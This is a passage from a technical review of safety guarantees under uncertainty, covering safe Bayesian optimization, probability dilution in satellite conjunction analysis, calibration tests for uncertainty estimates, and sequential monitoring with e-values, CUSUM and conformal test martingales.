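Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) provide better support in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*. They ran SafeOpt, which is designed to avoid all unsafe trials, with no measurement noise on the safety constraint and a kernel whose length scale was three times too long. For a considerable part of a 50-trial run, more than 30% of the settings tried so far were unsafe. With the correct kernel and a large enough $B$, SafeOpt tried no unsafe settings.

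### Three proposed repairs

Fiedler and colleagues propose taking the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. Their algorithm, LoSBO, declares a new setting $x$ safe if

$$y - E - L\,d(x', x) \ge h,$$

where $y$ is the performance measured at an earlier setting $x'$, $E$ is the largest possible measurement error, $L$ is the slope limit and $d$ is the distance between the settings. If the measured performance is 5, the threshold is 4, the noise is at most 0.2 and performance changes by at most 2 per unit, every setting within 0.4 units is safe. The Gaussian process still chooses which safe setting to try, so if it is overconfident it can waste trials but cannot cause an unsafe one.

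LoSBO had no violations on the same 100 functions, failed to start in only 0.018% of runs and reached 90.9% of the achievable improvement, more than any version of SafeOpt. These results depend on $E$ and $L$ being right. In the experiments, the researchers computed $L$ from the true function and added 10%, which no user can do with a real machine. However, engineers can often justify a slope limit from physics or a detailed simulation, as the 2025 follow-up points out. They have no comparable way to justify a norm.

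Capone and colleagues keep the Gaussian process but stop relying on a single length scale. They find a range that contains the true length scale with, say, 95% probability given the data, and compute the standard deviation from the shortest one in that range. The uncertainty then grows faster with distance from the measurements. On 850 measurements from a robot arm, the error bound of an ordinary Gaussian process failed at 98% of test points, and theirs failed at 8%. On Boston house prices, with 450 measurements, the failure rate fell only from 48% to 35%.

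These rates do not test their theorem, because they replaced its very large multiplier with a conventional small one. Their check also compares noisy measurements with a band for the noise-free function, so measurement noise accounts for part of the count. The comparison between methods is more informative than the rates.

They also tested a controller that uses the error bound to decide how strongly to correct a simulated robot arm. With only ten training measurements, the controller kept the tracking error within the specified limit when it used their bound. It exceeded the limit when it used an ordinary Gaussian process, which understated the uncertainty and so made the corrections too weak.

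Zhang and colleagues instead allow some unsafe trials. Their method raises the multiplier after unsafe trials and lowers it after safe ones, which keeps the share of unsafe trials below a chosen rate whatever the function looks like. If too many trials have been unsafe, it returns to the settings known to be safe at the start. One of their tests is film recommendation, where an unsafe trial is a film that the user rates below 4 out of 5. A 10% rate is easy to accept there, but it would be hard to accept if each unsafe trial destroyed a robot.

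### Overstating the uncertainty can also be dangerous

Inflating every estimate usually reduces exceedances, and designers may favor it because understating uncertainty does much more harm than overstating it. The reduction in exceedances is also one reason for tests that reject only overconfidence. But inflation can make a margin so wide that it leaves no action to take. In the SafeOpt experiments, doubling the correct norm raised the share of runs that never started from 30% to 68%.

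Suppose a vehicle 0.6 m wide has to pass through a 2 m gap. If it is centered, it has 0.7 m of clearance on each side. If the true standard deviation of its position error is 0.2 m, a one-in-a-thousand margin is 0.62 m and the vehicle fits. If the software overestimates the standard deviation as 0.3 m, the margin is 0.93 m and the planner finds no path. A warehouse robot can stop and wait, but a drone with a nearly empty battery cannot.

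Overstating uncertainty can even make a dangerous situation look safe. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, examine how operators decide whether to move a satellite to avoid another object. Tracking data give the estimated positions at closest approach, with a covariance matrix for the errors. The operator combines the two position uncertainties and drops the direction of relative motion, which leaves a two-dimensional normal distribution for the objects' relative position. The collision probability is the share of that distribution inside a circle whose radius $R$ is the sum of the objects' radii.

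If the standard deviation $\sigma$ is the same in both directions and the circle is small, the probability is approximately

$$P \approx \frac{R^2}{2\sigma^2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{D^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $D$ is the estimated miss distance. Take a miss distance of 1 km and a combined radius of 20 m. With $\sigma = 0.3$ km, the collision probability is about 9 in a million. It rises to a peak of about 150 in a million at $\sigma = 0.71$ km, and then it falls, reaching 8 in a million at 5 km. Good tracking and very poor tracking therefore give nearly the same reassuring number. With good tracking the number is low because the objects probably miss each other, and with poor tracking because the distribution is spread so thinly that little of it lies inside any 20 m circle.

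Balch and colleagues call this fall by its established name, probability dilution. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) derives it assuming that the covariance is known, so it can occur even when the covariance is correct. Dilution also means that inflating the estimate can backfire. If the true standard deviation is 0.71 km and a cautious engineer states 5 km, the computed probability falls by a factor of nearly 19.

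Balch and colleagues report that a NASA group monitored every encounter with a computed collision probability above 0.1 in a million and treated those above 440 in a million as high risk. The encounter described above never reaches the high-risk level, whatever the tracking quality. Once $\sigma$ exceeds about 0.67 km, no encounter between objects of this size can reach that level, even if the best estimate is a direct hit. The lower threshold would still keep such encounters under observation, which gives the operator time to collect better data.

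Balch and colleagues attribute the problem to what they call false confidence. They prove that whenever a probability distribution represents uncertainty about a fixed but unknown quantity, some false statements have a high chance of receiving a high probability. Here, the false statement is that the satellites will miss each other. A Bayesian can answer that the low collision probability is correct, because very few encounters with such vague data end in a collision. That is a fair defence of the calculation if every true position was equally plausible beforehand, but it does not justify using the probability as an alarm, because worse tracking would lower the probability and keep the alarm from sounding.

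Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2026), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, agree that the Bayesian calculation is misleading, but argue that a confidence distribution, which summarises confidence intervals at every level, avoids both false confidence and dilution. Two objects on a collision course would produce an estimated miss of at least 1 km about 0.4% of the time when the tracking error $\sigma$ is 0.3 km, 37% of the time at 0.71 km and 98% at 5 km. Because this percentage keeps rising as the tracking gets worse, poor data are not mistaken for evidence of safety, as they can be in the Bayesian calculation.

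Dilution arises when the dangerous region is small compared with the uncertainty. It does not arise at the straight cliff edge, because everything beyond the edge is dangerous, so widening the distribution moves more of it into danger, up to a limit of 50%. A motion planner that limits the computed probability of hitting a narrow post could make the same mistake, but one that adds $k\sigma$ to the clearance would not.

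Balch and colleagues recommend a distance rule of this kind for satellites, in which the operator moves the satellite whenever the uncertainty ellipsoids, drawn at a chosen number of standard deviations, overlap. In the two-dimensional case above, a three-sigma rule fails to warn of about 1.1% of true collision courses, however poor the tracking is. But it requires many more manoeuvres, because at $\sigma = 5$ km the operator would have to move for any estimated miss of less than about 15 km. The rule also depends on $\sigma$ being right, and if the true standard deviation is twice the stated one, it misses about 32% of collision courses.

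## Testing calibration from observed errors

An engineer can use past predictions and their outcomes to test whether an uncertainty estimate was calibrated. The engineer assumes that the stated uncertainty is right, works out how the errors should be distributed, and rejects the estimate if the observed errors would be too improbable under that distribution. The usual cut-off is 5%, so a correct estimate fails about one test in twenty. The tests below each use a fixed batch of data. Repeated testing while the system runs requires other methods.

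### Counting misses

The simplest test counts how many outcomes fell outside their intervals. If the cases are independent and the 95% intervals are right, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution. Ten or more misses in 100 cases would then occur only about 3% of the time, so the engineer rejects the intervals if there are ten or more. If the true coverage is only 90%, which doubles the expected number of misses, this test rejects the intervals 55% of the time.

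Bank regulators apply the same test to the loss limits that banks forecast for each trading day. A 99% limit should be exceeded on two or three days out of 250. An accurate model has exactly five exceedances in 6.7% of such samples, according to the rules of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), and five or more in 10.8%, according to the binomial distribution. The BIS therefore grades results as green for up to four exceedances, amber for five to nine and red for ten or more. A model with twice the stated exceedance rate is still graded green 44% of the time.

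Testing several levels uses more of the data. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (Kratz, Lok and McNeil, 2016) counts exceedances of a 97.5% limit and several higher limits, then compares all the counts with their expected values in one test. In the paper's simulations, testing four or more levels detected bad models much more often than testing one. If each level is tested separately, the risk of rejecting a correct estimate grows with the number of tests. With ten independent tests at 5%, a correct estimate has a 40% chance of failing at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which controls false rejections but makes each test less sensitive.

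### Where each outcome falls in its distribution

If the system states a whole distribution, the engineer can use every outcome and not only the misses. The probability integral transform replaces each outcome $y$ with the probability that the forecast gave to a value that low or lower:

$$u = F(y).$$

If the robot's software estimates a distance of 1.5 m with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, and the true distance is 1.2 m, then $u = 0.16$. When the forecast distributions are correct, a tenth of the outcomes fall in the lowest tenth of their distributions, a tenth in the next, and so on, so a histogram of $u$ is flat.

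Overconfidence makes the histogram U-shaped. If the true standard deviation is twice the stated one, the lowest and highest tenths each hold 26% of the outcomes, and the two middle tenths each hold 5%. Underconfidence produces a hump in the middle, and bias produces a slope. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows the histograms for stated standard deviations that are too small, right and too large. As *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) notes, a test alone does not identify the kind of error that caused a rejection, so analysts usually plot the histogram too.

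A chi-square test can compare the heights of the histogram bars, but its result depends on the choice of bins. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) recommends tests without bins, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between $u$ and the fraction of values below $u$, for $u$ from 0 to 1. At the 5% level, the test rejects calibration when this gap exceeds about 0.136 with 100 cases, or 0.071 with 365.

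Valentin folds the values around the middle:

$$v = |2u - 1|.$$

An outcome lies inside the central 95% interval exactly when its folded value $v$ is at most 0.95, and the same holds at every other level. The fraction of folded values at or below a level is therefore the coverage at that level, so one Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on $v$ checks coverage at all levels at once.

### Errors in several dimensions

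A position error on a plane has two components, and the stated uncertainty is a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The squared Mahalanobis distance measures the error $e$ relative to that matrix:

$$D^2 = e^\top \Sigma^{-1} e.$$

When the components are independent, $D^2$ is the sum of the squared normalised errors. If the robot's estimated standard deviation is 0.3 m forwards and 0.1 m sideways, an error of 0.6 m forwards and 0.1 m sideways gives $D^2 = 4 + 1 = 5$. An error of 0.3 m in each direction is shorter but gives $D^2 = 1 + 9 = 10$. If the estimate is right and the errors are normally distributed, $D^2$ follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are components. In two dimensions, a value of 5 or more has a probability of 8.2%, and a value of 10 or more has a probability of 0.7%.

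Engineers use this distance to check Kalman filters. They call it the normalised estimation error squared when they compute it from the true state, and the normalised innovation squared when they compute it from the gap between a predicted and an actual measurement. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) points out that the true-state version requires a simulation or an external reference system, while the measurement version works in the field. However, the measurement version can miss errors when the measurements agree with one another but are all wrong, as they were for the drone tracker described earlier.

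A correct filter's true-state distance should, on average, equal the number of state variables. *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) warns that a single run is not enough to test this, and averages the distance over many simulated runs at each moment. The sum over independent runs also follows a chi-square distribution, which *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) uses to set an acceptance range. With four state variables and 50 runs, the sum has 200 degrees of freedom, and a correct filter's average should fall between 3.25 and 4.82 in 95% of checks.

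A higher average suggests overconfidence or bias. *An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties* (2015) describes a typical cause in robots that map their surroundings as they move. The filter's uncertainty shrinks in a direction about which the sensors give no information.

The average of $D^2$ reacts more strongly to overconfidence than to excess caution. For a single state variable it should be 1, but it rises to 4 if the true standard deviation is twice the stated one and falls to 0.25 if it is half the stated one. Sumler, Devlin and colleagues (2025), in *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, want the same asymmetry for classifiers. When the distribution is normal, their score reduces to half the excess of $D^2$ over its expected value. However, for a yes-or-no prediction, a model that always answers 50% gets a perfect score regardless of the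 outcome.

Misstated variances in different directions can also offset each other in the average of $D^2$. Suppose the true variance is 1.8 times the stated one forwards and 0.2 times the stated one sideways. The average is exactly 2, as it should be, but if the cliff is straight ahead, forward errors exceed a one-in-a-thousand margin about eleven times as often as stated. An engineer should therefore also test the error in the direction where the margin applies.

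### Splitting the cases by stated uncertainty

Every test so far averages over situations, so it can miss the cancellation described earlier. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example. The outcome follows a standard normal distribution. The forecaster ignores it, draws its own standard normal number $z$, and states a Cauchy distribution, a bell shape with very heavy tails, whose width is $|z|$. The ratio of two independent standard normal numbers follows a standard Cauchy distribution, so the histogram of $u$ is flat. The forecast therefore passes every test of flatness, even though its stated uncertainty is pure noise.

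Levi and colleagues propose sorting the cases by stated standard deviation and splitting them into bins of equal size. In each bin, the root mean square error should match the root of the average stated variance. If a bin's stated figure is 0.1 m but its root mean square error is 0.2 m, the planner keeps half the margin it needs whenever the software reports about 0.1 m. Their summary score averages the relative gap between stated and observed error over the bins.

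An uncertainty estimate that never changes can still get a perfect score. If the software always states 0.3 m and the overall error is 0.3 m, every bin agrees on average, even if the errors are small on dry floors and large on wet ones. Levi and colleagues therefore also report how much the stated values vary, but that does not show whether they are larger where the errors are larger. To check this, the engineer has to separate the wet-floor cases from the dry-floor ones. *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) calls calibration across stated uncertainties "consistency" and calibration across input features "adaptivity". It finds that most validation methods in chemistry and materials science use only the errors and the stated uncertainties, which is enough to test consistency but not adaptivity.

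Splitting the errors into bins leaves fewer cases in each, so the estimates are noisier. With 30 normally distributed errors, the root mean square varies by about 13% from sample to sample, and with 120 by about 6.5%. But too few bins can hide the failure. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (2023) reanalysed published results from materials science and found that diagrams with a few bins and no error bars often made calibration look better than it was. With finer bins, calibration was uneven in every dataset, although it was rather good on average.

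### Tests that reject only overconfidence

Valentin proposes two changes to these tests for safety-critical use. The first is to reject only overconfidence, as described earlier. For the folded values, this means looking only at how far coverage falls short of the stated level:

$$D^+ = \max_{\lambda}\,\big[\lambda - \hat c(\lambda)\big].$$

Here $\hat c(\lambda)$ is the observed coverage at level $\lambda$. At the 5% significance level, the test rejects when this shortfall exceeds about 0.122 with 100 cases, or 0.064 with 365 cases.

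The other change adds a tolerance band to the test. Suppose the true standard deviation is 3% larger than stated. The 95% intervals then have 94.3% coverage, which few engineers would mind, but a test of the standard deviation can be expected to reject the estimate after around 2,100 cases. With a tolerance of 0.02, the test rejects only when the data show that true coverage is more than two percentage points too low.

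If the test rejects the stated variances, Valentin recommends inflating them until it passes, and says this is always the right direction to adjust them. That is true when the variances set how far to stay from a cliff, but not when they are used to calculate satellite collision probabilities, where inflating them can hide the danger.

Valentin also claims, as an advantage, that the one-sided folded test is "effectively blind to bias". This is wrong for large biases. If every estimate is off by one standard deviation and the spread is right, the 95% intervals contain only 83% of outcomes. The largest shortfall is 0.21, at about the 72% level, where actual coverage is 52%. This is well above the threshold even with 100 cases. With 365 cases, the expected shortfall reaches the threshold at a bias of about half a standard deviation.

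The test misses small biases, which can still matter for a margin. A bias of a quarter of a standard deviation towards the cliff lowers the coverage of 95% intervals only to 94.3%, but it raises a one-in-a-thousand exceedance risk to 2.3 in a thousand. Folding removes the direction of the error, which the margin at a cliff edge depends on. Testing the unfolded values on the dangerous side alone preserves that direction.

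Valentin's extension to several dimensions also contains a mistake. He converts $D^2$ to a value between 0 and 1 with the chi-square distribution and then folds that value. But $D^2$ already ignores direction, so a converted value near 1 means that the error was surprisingly large, and a value near 0 means that it was surprisingly small. Folding moves both toward 1, which makes a cautious estimate look overconfident. In two dimensions, stated standard deviations twice as large as the true ones would give a shortfall of 0.19, and the test would probably reject the estimate with only 100 cases. The engineer should leave out the folding step.

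### A weather forecaster and a robot

Valentin tried the tests on daily high temperatures at one weather station in 2016. A simple regression on the preceding 30 days gave a normal distribution for the next day's high, with an average stated standard deviation of 3.2 °C. He tested the resulting 365 forecasts and outcomes at the 5% level.

| Test | No tolerance | Tolerance of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage at 18 levels, with Bonferroni correction | Reject | Pass |
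| Folded values, one-sided | Pass | Pass |
| Unfolded values | Reject | Reject |

Valentin attributes the rejection of the unfolded values (p = 0.001) to a small bias in the forecasts, but he reports that the average forecast matched the average temperature to a tenth of a degree. A constant bias would have to be about a quarter of a standard deviation, or 0.8 °C, to explain the result. Skewed errors are a more likely cause, since many small errors one way and a few large ones the other can average out to zero and still tilt the histogram.

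The disagreement between the other two tests matters more for safety. The coverage test detected that coverage was too low at several high levels, but the folded test did not. The folded test, which Valentin prefers for its greater overall sensitivity, is more sensitive near the middle of the range. But it allows the same shortfall at every level, and high levels need a tighter limit because coverage there varies less by chance. At the 95% level, with 365 forecasts, the folded test accepts coverage down to 88.6%, while the corrected coverage test rejects coverage below about 91.5%.

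He also split the forecasts by stated uncertainty into three bins of about 122, and all three passed. This is weak evidence, because the tolerance and the correction for 18 levels let a bin pass with about 18 misses at the 95% level, where six are expected.

The second experiment simulated a robot that finds its position from its distances to known beacons. It used a particle filter, which represents the uncertainty as a cloud of 500 possible positions. The robot drifted slightly, and the filter's motion model did not include the drift. At each step, Valentin drew a random direction and checked whether, along that direction, the true position lay in the middle 90% of the cloud. A running measure of evidence rose after a miss and fell slightly after a hit, and an alarm sounded if it passed 20.

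He ran 20 simulations of 500 steps at each of three drift speeds. No runs produced an alarm at half the baseline drift. Three did at the baseline, after a median of about 330 steps, and nine did at twice the baseline, after a median of about 143. More drift led to more and earlier alarms, as it should, but even at the highest speed 11 of the 20 runs ended without one. This is because drift pushes the error in one direction, while the test measures error along random directions, which often run across the drift.

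### How many observations a test needs

Some calibration failures can be detected from a handful of errors. Suppose the true standard deviation is twice the stated one, and an engineer has ten independent, normally distributed errors. The engineer divides each error by the stated standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. If the stated value were correct, this sum would exceed 18.3 only 5% of the time. Because the squared terms are four times as large on average, it exceeds 18.3 about 92% of the time.

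Confirming a small exceedance rate takes far more data. A three-sigma margin should have an exceedance rate of 0.135%. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate $p$ is below that, the engineer needs enough observations without an exceedance that such a clean record would be improbable at the higher rate:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05.$$

For $p = 0.00135$ this gives $n \approx 2{,}200$. A single exceedance raises the requirement to about 3,500. A margin with a true exceedance rate of 0.135% would have no exceedances in 2,200 observations only 5% of the time, and one with half that rate only 22% of the time. To have a good chance of passing, a margin therefore needs a true rate well below the claimed 0.135%.

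The two figures differ so much because the ten-error test assumes the shape of the distribution. It treats the errors as normal, so a wrong scale affects small and large errors alike and any error can reveal it. A tail can also be wrong on its own. For example, the earlier errors with Student's *t* distribution have 95% intervals that are exactly right, but they exceed a one-in-a-thousand margin 7.6 times in a thousand. Their average squared normalised error is 1.14, close to the correct value of 1. In the folded test, their coverage falls short by at most 1.5 percentage points, and the threshold doesn't drop that low until there are about 6,700 cases.

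Counting how often errors exceed the safety margin works better than a general-purpose calibration test. If the uncertainty estimate is correct, 1,000 observations contain one exceedance on average, and four or more only 2% of the time. With the heavy-tailed errors, they contain four or more about 94% of the time. A general-purpose test needs several times as much data to detect the same failure because it mostly responds to errors well inside the margin.

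Other tests give more weight to the extremes. The Anderson–Darling test, included in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026), counts departures near 0 and 1 more heavily. Allen and colleagues check two tail conditions, occurrence and severity, separately. For occurrence, they divide the number of outcomes above a high threshold by the sum of the stated probabilities of exceeding it. For severity, they apply the probability integral transform to the outcomes that exceeded the threshold, using only the part of the forecast beyond it. The engineer has to choose a threshold high enough to represent the tail but low enough to leave some data.

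### When errors are correlated

All these sample sizes assume independent errors, which a filter's successive position errors are not. *Metric Hub* (2026) gives the usual formula for the number of independent observations that would be as informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_k \rho_k},$$

where $\rho_k$ is the correlation between values *k* steps apart. If the correlation fades geometrically from a first value $\rho$, this becomes $n(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) applies that version to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and finds a loss of only 11% at a correlation of 0.061. A robot that takes ten steps a second might have a correlation of 0.9 between successive errors. Then 500 steps are worth only about 26 independent errors for detecting a bias, and about 52 for checking the standard deviation, because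 squared errors are less strongly correlated.

An engineer who ignores the correlation may reject a correct estimate because one unlucky stretch looks like many separate misses, or accept a poor one because a long, quiet run looks like strong evidence. The largest errors are also misleading. *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit* (2021) reports that the extremes of a correlated sample are less extreme on average than those of an independent one. A common remedy is to keep only every tenth or hundredth value. When a whole day's errors share one cause, such as a wet floor, the number of days matters more than the number of steps.

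Valentin acknowledges that consecutive robot positions violate the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test's independence assumption, but still applies the test to them in a follow-up that replaces the particle cloud with a normal distribution. The test rejects with p = 0.046, but even a modest correlation between positions would overturn that result. He argues that the running measure of evidence avoids the problem, but this is true only if each interval has a 90% chance of containing the true position regardless of what happened before. A filter that never learns its true position cannot meet that condition, so the stated limit on false alarms does not strictly apply.

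For predictions one step ahead, by contrast, correlation is evidence of a calibration failure. *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management* (2017) simulates forecasts that ignore changes in volatility. Their values of $u$ are uniform, so a histogram looks flat, but large errors cluster in time. The errors may alternate in direction, which hides this pattern in $u$. The folded value $|2u-1|$ measures how far each outcome fell from the middle of the forecast distribution, regardless of direction, so its correlation from one prediction to the next can reveal the clustering.

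## Monitoring calibration while the system runs

A moving robot produces a new error at every step, and its operators want to know about a calibration failure soon after it begins. A monitor therefore has to test calibration again at every step, but ordinary statistical tests raise too many false alarms when repeated this way.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if the engineer applies it once. If the engineer repeats the test after every new error, using all the errors so far, the chance of at least one false alarm grows. For a test of whether normally distributed errors average zero, that chance is 19% after ten errors, 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000, and it approaches certainty if monitoring never stops. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* demonstrates the same problem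 with simulated yes-or-no data. A standard confidence bound with a 10% error rate was reliable at any single sample size, but recomputing it as data arrived soon pushed the false-alarm rate above 10%.

Testing each new error on its own can cause too many false alarms. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, point out that a rule with a 5% error rate flags up to one normal observation in twenty. On a robot that takes ten steps a second, that can mean a false alarm every two seconds. A Bonferroni correction can divide the 5% among infinitely many tests, for example in shares that shrink as 1/*i*², which gives the hundredth test a p-value cut-off of about three in a million. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but it wastes evidence because it ignores that consecutive tests share almost all their data.

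### Evidence as a bet

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most one if the tested hypothesis is true. It is like the money held by a gambler who starts with one unit and bets some of it against the hypothesis before each step, at odds that give no profit on average if the hypothesis is true. Turning one unit into 100 would then take a lot of luck, so it is strong evidence that the hypothesis is false.

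The gambler's wealth is a test supermartingale if, under the hypothesis, its expected next value is never larger than its current value, whatever has happened so far. Ville's inequality limits the chance that such wealth ever becomes large:

$$P(\text{wealth ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \le \alpha.$$

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 100. No stopping rule makes such bets profitable on average, so the expected final wealth is at most one, but it would be above one if the chance of reaching 100 were above 1%. An engineer who sounds the alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the monitor checks and however long it runs.

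Take the hypothesis that the exceedance risk is at most 5% at every step. Let $Z_t$ be 1 if the error at step $t$ exceeds the margin and 0 otherwise, and update the evidence by

$$E_t = E_{t-1}\,[1 + 3(Z_t - 0.05)], \qquad E_0 = 1.$$

Each exceedance multiplies the evidence by 3.85, and any other outcome multiplies it by 0.85. The average factor is 0.05 × 3.85 + 0.95 × 0.85 = 1 if the risk is exactly 5%, and less than 1 if the risk is lower.

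Now suppose the risk has become 20%. The logarithm of the evidence grows on average by 0.2 ln 3.85 + 0.8 ln 0.85 = 0.14 per step. At that rate it would reach ln 100 = 4.6 in about 33 steps, with about seven exceedances. The average delay is nearer 37 steps because the evidence can pass 100 only at an exceedance and usually overshoots that threshold. Individual runs vary widely, and roughly one in ten needs 70 or more steps.

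The hypothesis concerns the risk at each step, given everything known when the controller acts. The exceedances don't have to be independent, but each outcome must be known before the monitor places its next bet. One-step-ahead predictions meet this condition, but a filter's position estimates don't if the true position is never observed (see the previous section).

The stake of 3 suits a true risk near 20%. If the true risk is 10%, the evidence shrinks by about 1% per step, so the alarm may never sound even though the risk is twice what the designers accepted. A stake of 1 would detect that failure in about 223 steps, but at a risk of 20% it would need 50 steps, compared with 33 for the stake of 3. Valentin notes that the average of several e-values is also an e-value, so the engineer can use both stakes. Splitting the starting unit equally between them at most halves the evidence compared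 with using the better stake alone, which adds about five steps at a risk of 20%.

The monitor can also learn its bets from earlier outcomes, provided it fixes each bet before the next outcome arrives. Hore, Wang and Ramdas (2026), in *Online monotone density estimation and log-optimal calibration*, give a method that weights a set of candidate bets by how well each would have done so far. (Trakas and colleagues use e-values for a different purpose, to certify that a smaller margin is safe.)

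### How soon an alarm can come

If the accepted risk is $p_0$ and the true risk is $p$, no choice of stake makes the logarithm of the evidence grow faster, on average, than

$$D = p\ln\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}$$

per step. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data distinguish two distributions. The evidence has to gain $\ln(1/\alpha)$, so the average delay is at least

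$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}.$$

The limit also applies to tests that do not use bets, if they use only whether each error exceeded the margin. An alarm that is certain to sound after a failure, and sounds with probability at most $\alpha$ if there is no failure, requires $\ln(1/\alpha)$ of evidence on average, and each step supplies only $D$.

The table gives the limit for a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, when the failure is present from the start.

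| Accepted risk | True risk | Shortest average delay | Exceedances in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 223 steps | 22 |
| 5% | 20% | 33 steps | 7 |
| 5% | 50% | 6 steps | 3 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 11,900 steps | 24 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 330 steps | 3 |

Reducing the allowed chance of a false alarm from 1% to 0.1% raises the second delay only from 33 steps to 49. Small failures take a very long time to detect. The number of exceedances before the alarm depends mainly on how many times larger the risk has become, and hardly at all on the accepted risk. If the risk doubles, a system designed for a one-in-a-thousand risk therefore has about as many exceedances before the alarm as a system designed for one in twenty, but over a much longer time.

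In the earlier software upgrade, the stated standard deviation was half the true one, and errors exceeded the one-in-a-thousand margin 61 times in a thousand. With the best stake, each exceedance multiplies the evidence by 61, so an alarm that sounds when the evidence reaches 100 usually sounds at the second exceedance, after 33 steps on average. If the robot works right up to its margin, the first exceedance takes it over the edge before the alarm sounds.

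A monitor detects failures sooner if it bets on the size of every normalised error. If the errors are normally distributed, it detects the same failure in about eight steps, during which an average of 0.5 exceedances occur. But it tests a stronger hypothesis, which includes the shape of the error distribution, and it can still detect the failure too late. During the delay, something other than the failed margin must keep the system safe, such as a fixed extra clearance, a speed low enough for the robot to stop when an error becomes visible, or a fallback control action known to be safe without relying on the doubtful estimate.

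### When the failure comes late

Most systems work properly for a long time before they fail, which makes the simple monitor slower to detect the failure. While the true risk is 5%, the evidence in the example typically shrinks by about 8% per step, because the gambler keeps losing small bets. After 1,000 steps at that risk, it is around 10⁻³⁸. If the risk then rises to 20%, the evidence takes about 620 steps to return to 1 and another 33 to reach 100.

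The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, avoids this by never letting the evidence start a step below one:

$$W_t = \max(W_{t-1},\,1)\,[1 + 3(Z_t - 0.05)].$$

The name comes from taking logarithms, which turns the product into a sum that cannot start below zero. In the classical version, the factor is the ratio of two known distributions, one for before the change and one for after it. Aircraft landing systems use monitors of this kind. With the factor above, the test needs only the accepted 5% limit, and its delay is about 33 steps or less, however long the system was healthy.

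However, each reset gives the gambler money they didn't win, so Ville's inequality no longer applies and a false alarm is certain to happen eventually. The usual guarantee is a minimum average run length, which is the mean time to a false alarm when nothing is wrong. A threshold of 100 guarantees an average of at least 100 steps. In the example, the actual average is about 1,900 steps, or three minutes at ten steps a second.

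Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, warn that a detector with a long average time to a false alarm can still have a substantial chance of raising one early. For their detectors and the CUSUM above, the chance of a false alarm within $m$ steps is at most $m$ divided by the threshold. To guarantee a chance of at most 1% over 100,000 steps with this bound, the engineer needs a threshold of ten million, which raises the detection delay to about 115 steps.

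Restarts can also be arranged without adding new money. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, divide the one starting unit among gamblers who begin at different steps. Each gambler bets nothing until their turn, so the one who starts just after the change still has their full share. The shares must add up to one, so later gamblers start with less. However, the shares shrink slowly enough that the extra detection delay grows only logarithmically with the length of the healthy period.

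The next table applies the three approaches to the running example, with the risk rising from 5% to 20% and the alarm at 100. The delays come from average growth rates and ignore overshoot. The restart column counts only the gambler who starts right after the change, so it slightly overstates the delay.

| Healthy steps before the failure | One running product | Restarts with a shared unit | CUSUM |
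|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 40 | 33 |
| 100 | 95 | 91 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 656 | 113 | 33 |
| 100,000 | 62,000 | 153 | 33 |
| Chance of ever raising a false alarm | at most 1% | at most 1% | 100% |

Restarting the monitor hardly helps after 100 healthy steps but makes a large difference after 1,000. Liu and colleagues also prove that some growth in the detection delay is unavoidable. If the chance of ever raising a false alarm must stay below $\alpha$, then for every large $t$ there is a failure time between $t$ and $2t$ at which the expected delay is at least of order $\ln(t/\alpha)/D$, even for a monitor that knows both distributions. For a machine with regular inspections, it is often enough to limit false alarms within each inspection period, and the engineer can restart the monitor at each inspection.

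### Comparing new errors with old ones

The exceedance test requires a stated limit on the risk. Conformal test martingales, which Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003, instead test exchangeability, the assumption behind conformal prediction. The monitor gives each case a score, such as the size of the error. The conformal p-value is the fraction of all scores so far that are at least as large as the newest one, counting the newest itself and breaking ties at random. Under exchangeability, these p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the errors.

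The gambler bets on where the next p-value will fall. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses factors of the form $1 + \epsilon(p - 0.5)$, where $\epsilon$ is −1 to bet on small p-values, 1 to bet on large ones and 0 to place no bet. If the errors grow, their p-values shrink and the bet on small p-values gains.

A change that comes early, before the growing comparison pool holds many healthy errors, can go undetected because errors from after the change also enter the pool. Suppose 100 healthy errors are followed by errors that are all larger. The first larger error has a p-value below 0.01, and the bet on small p-values multiplies the evidence by almost 1.5. After 100 large errors, the next p-value averages 0.25 and the factor averages 1.25. After 900, the factor averages about 1.05.

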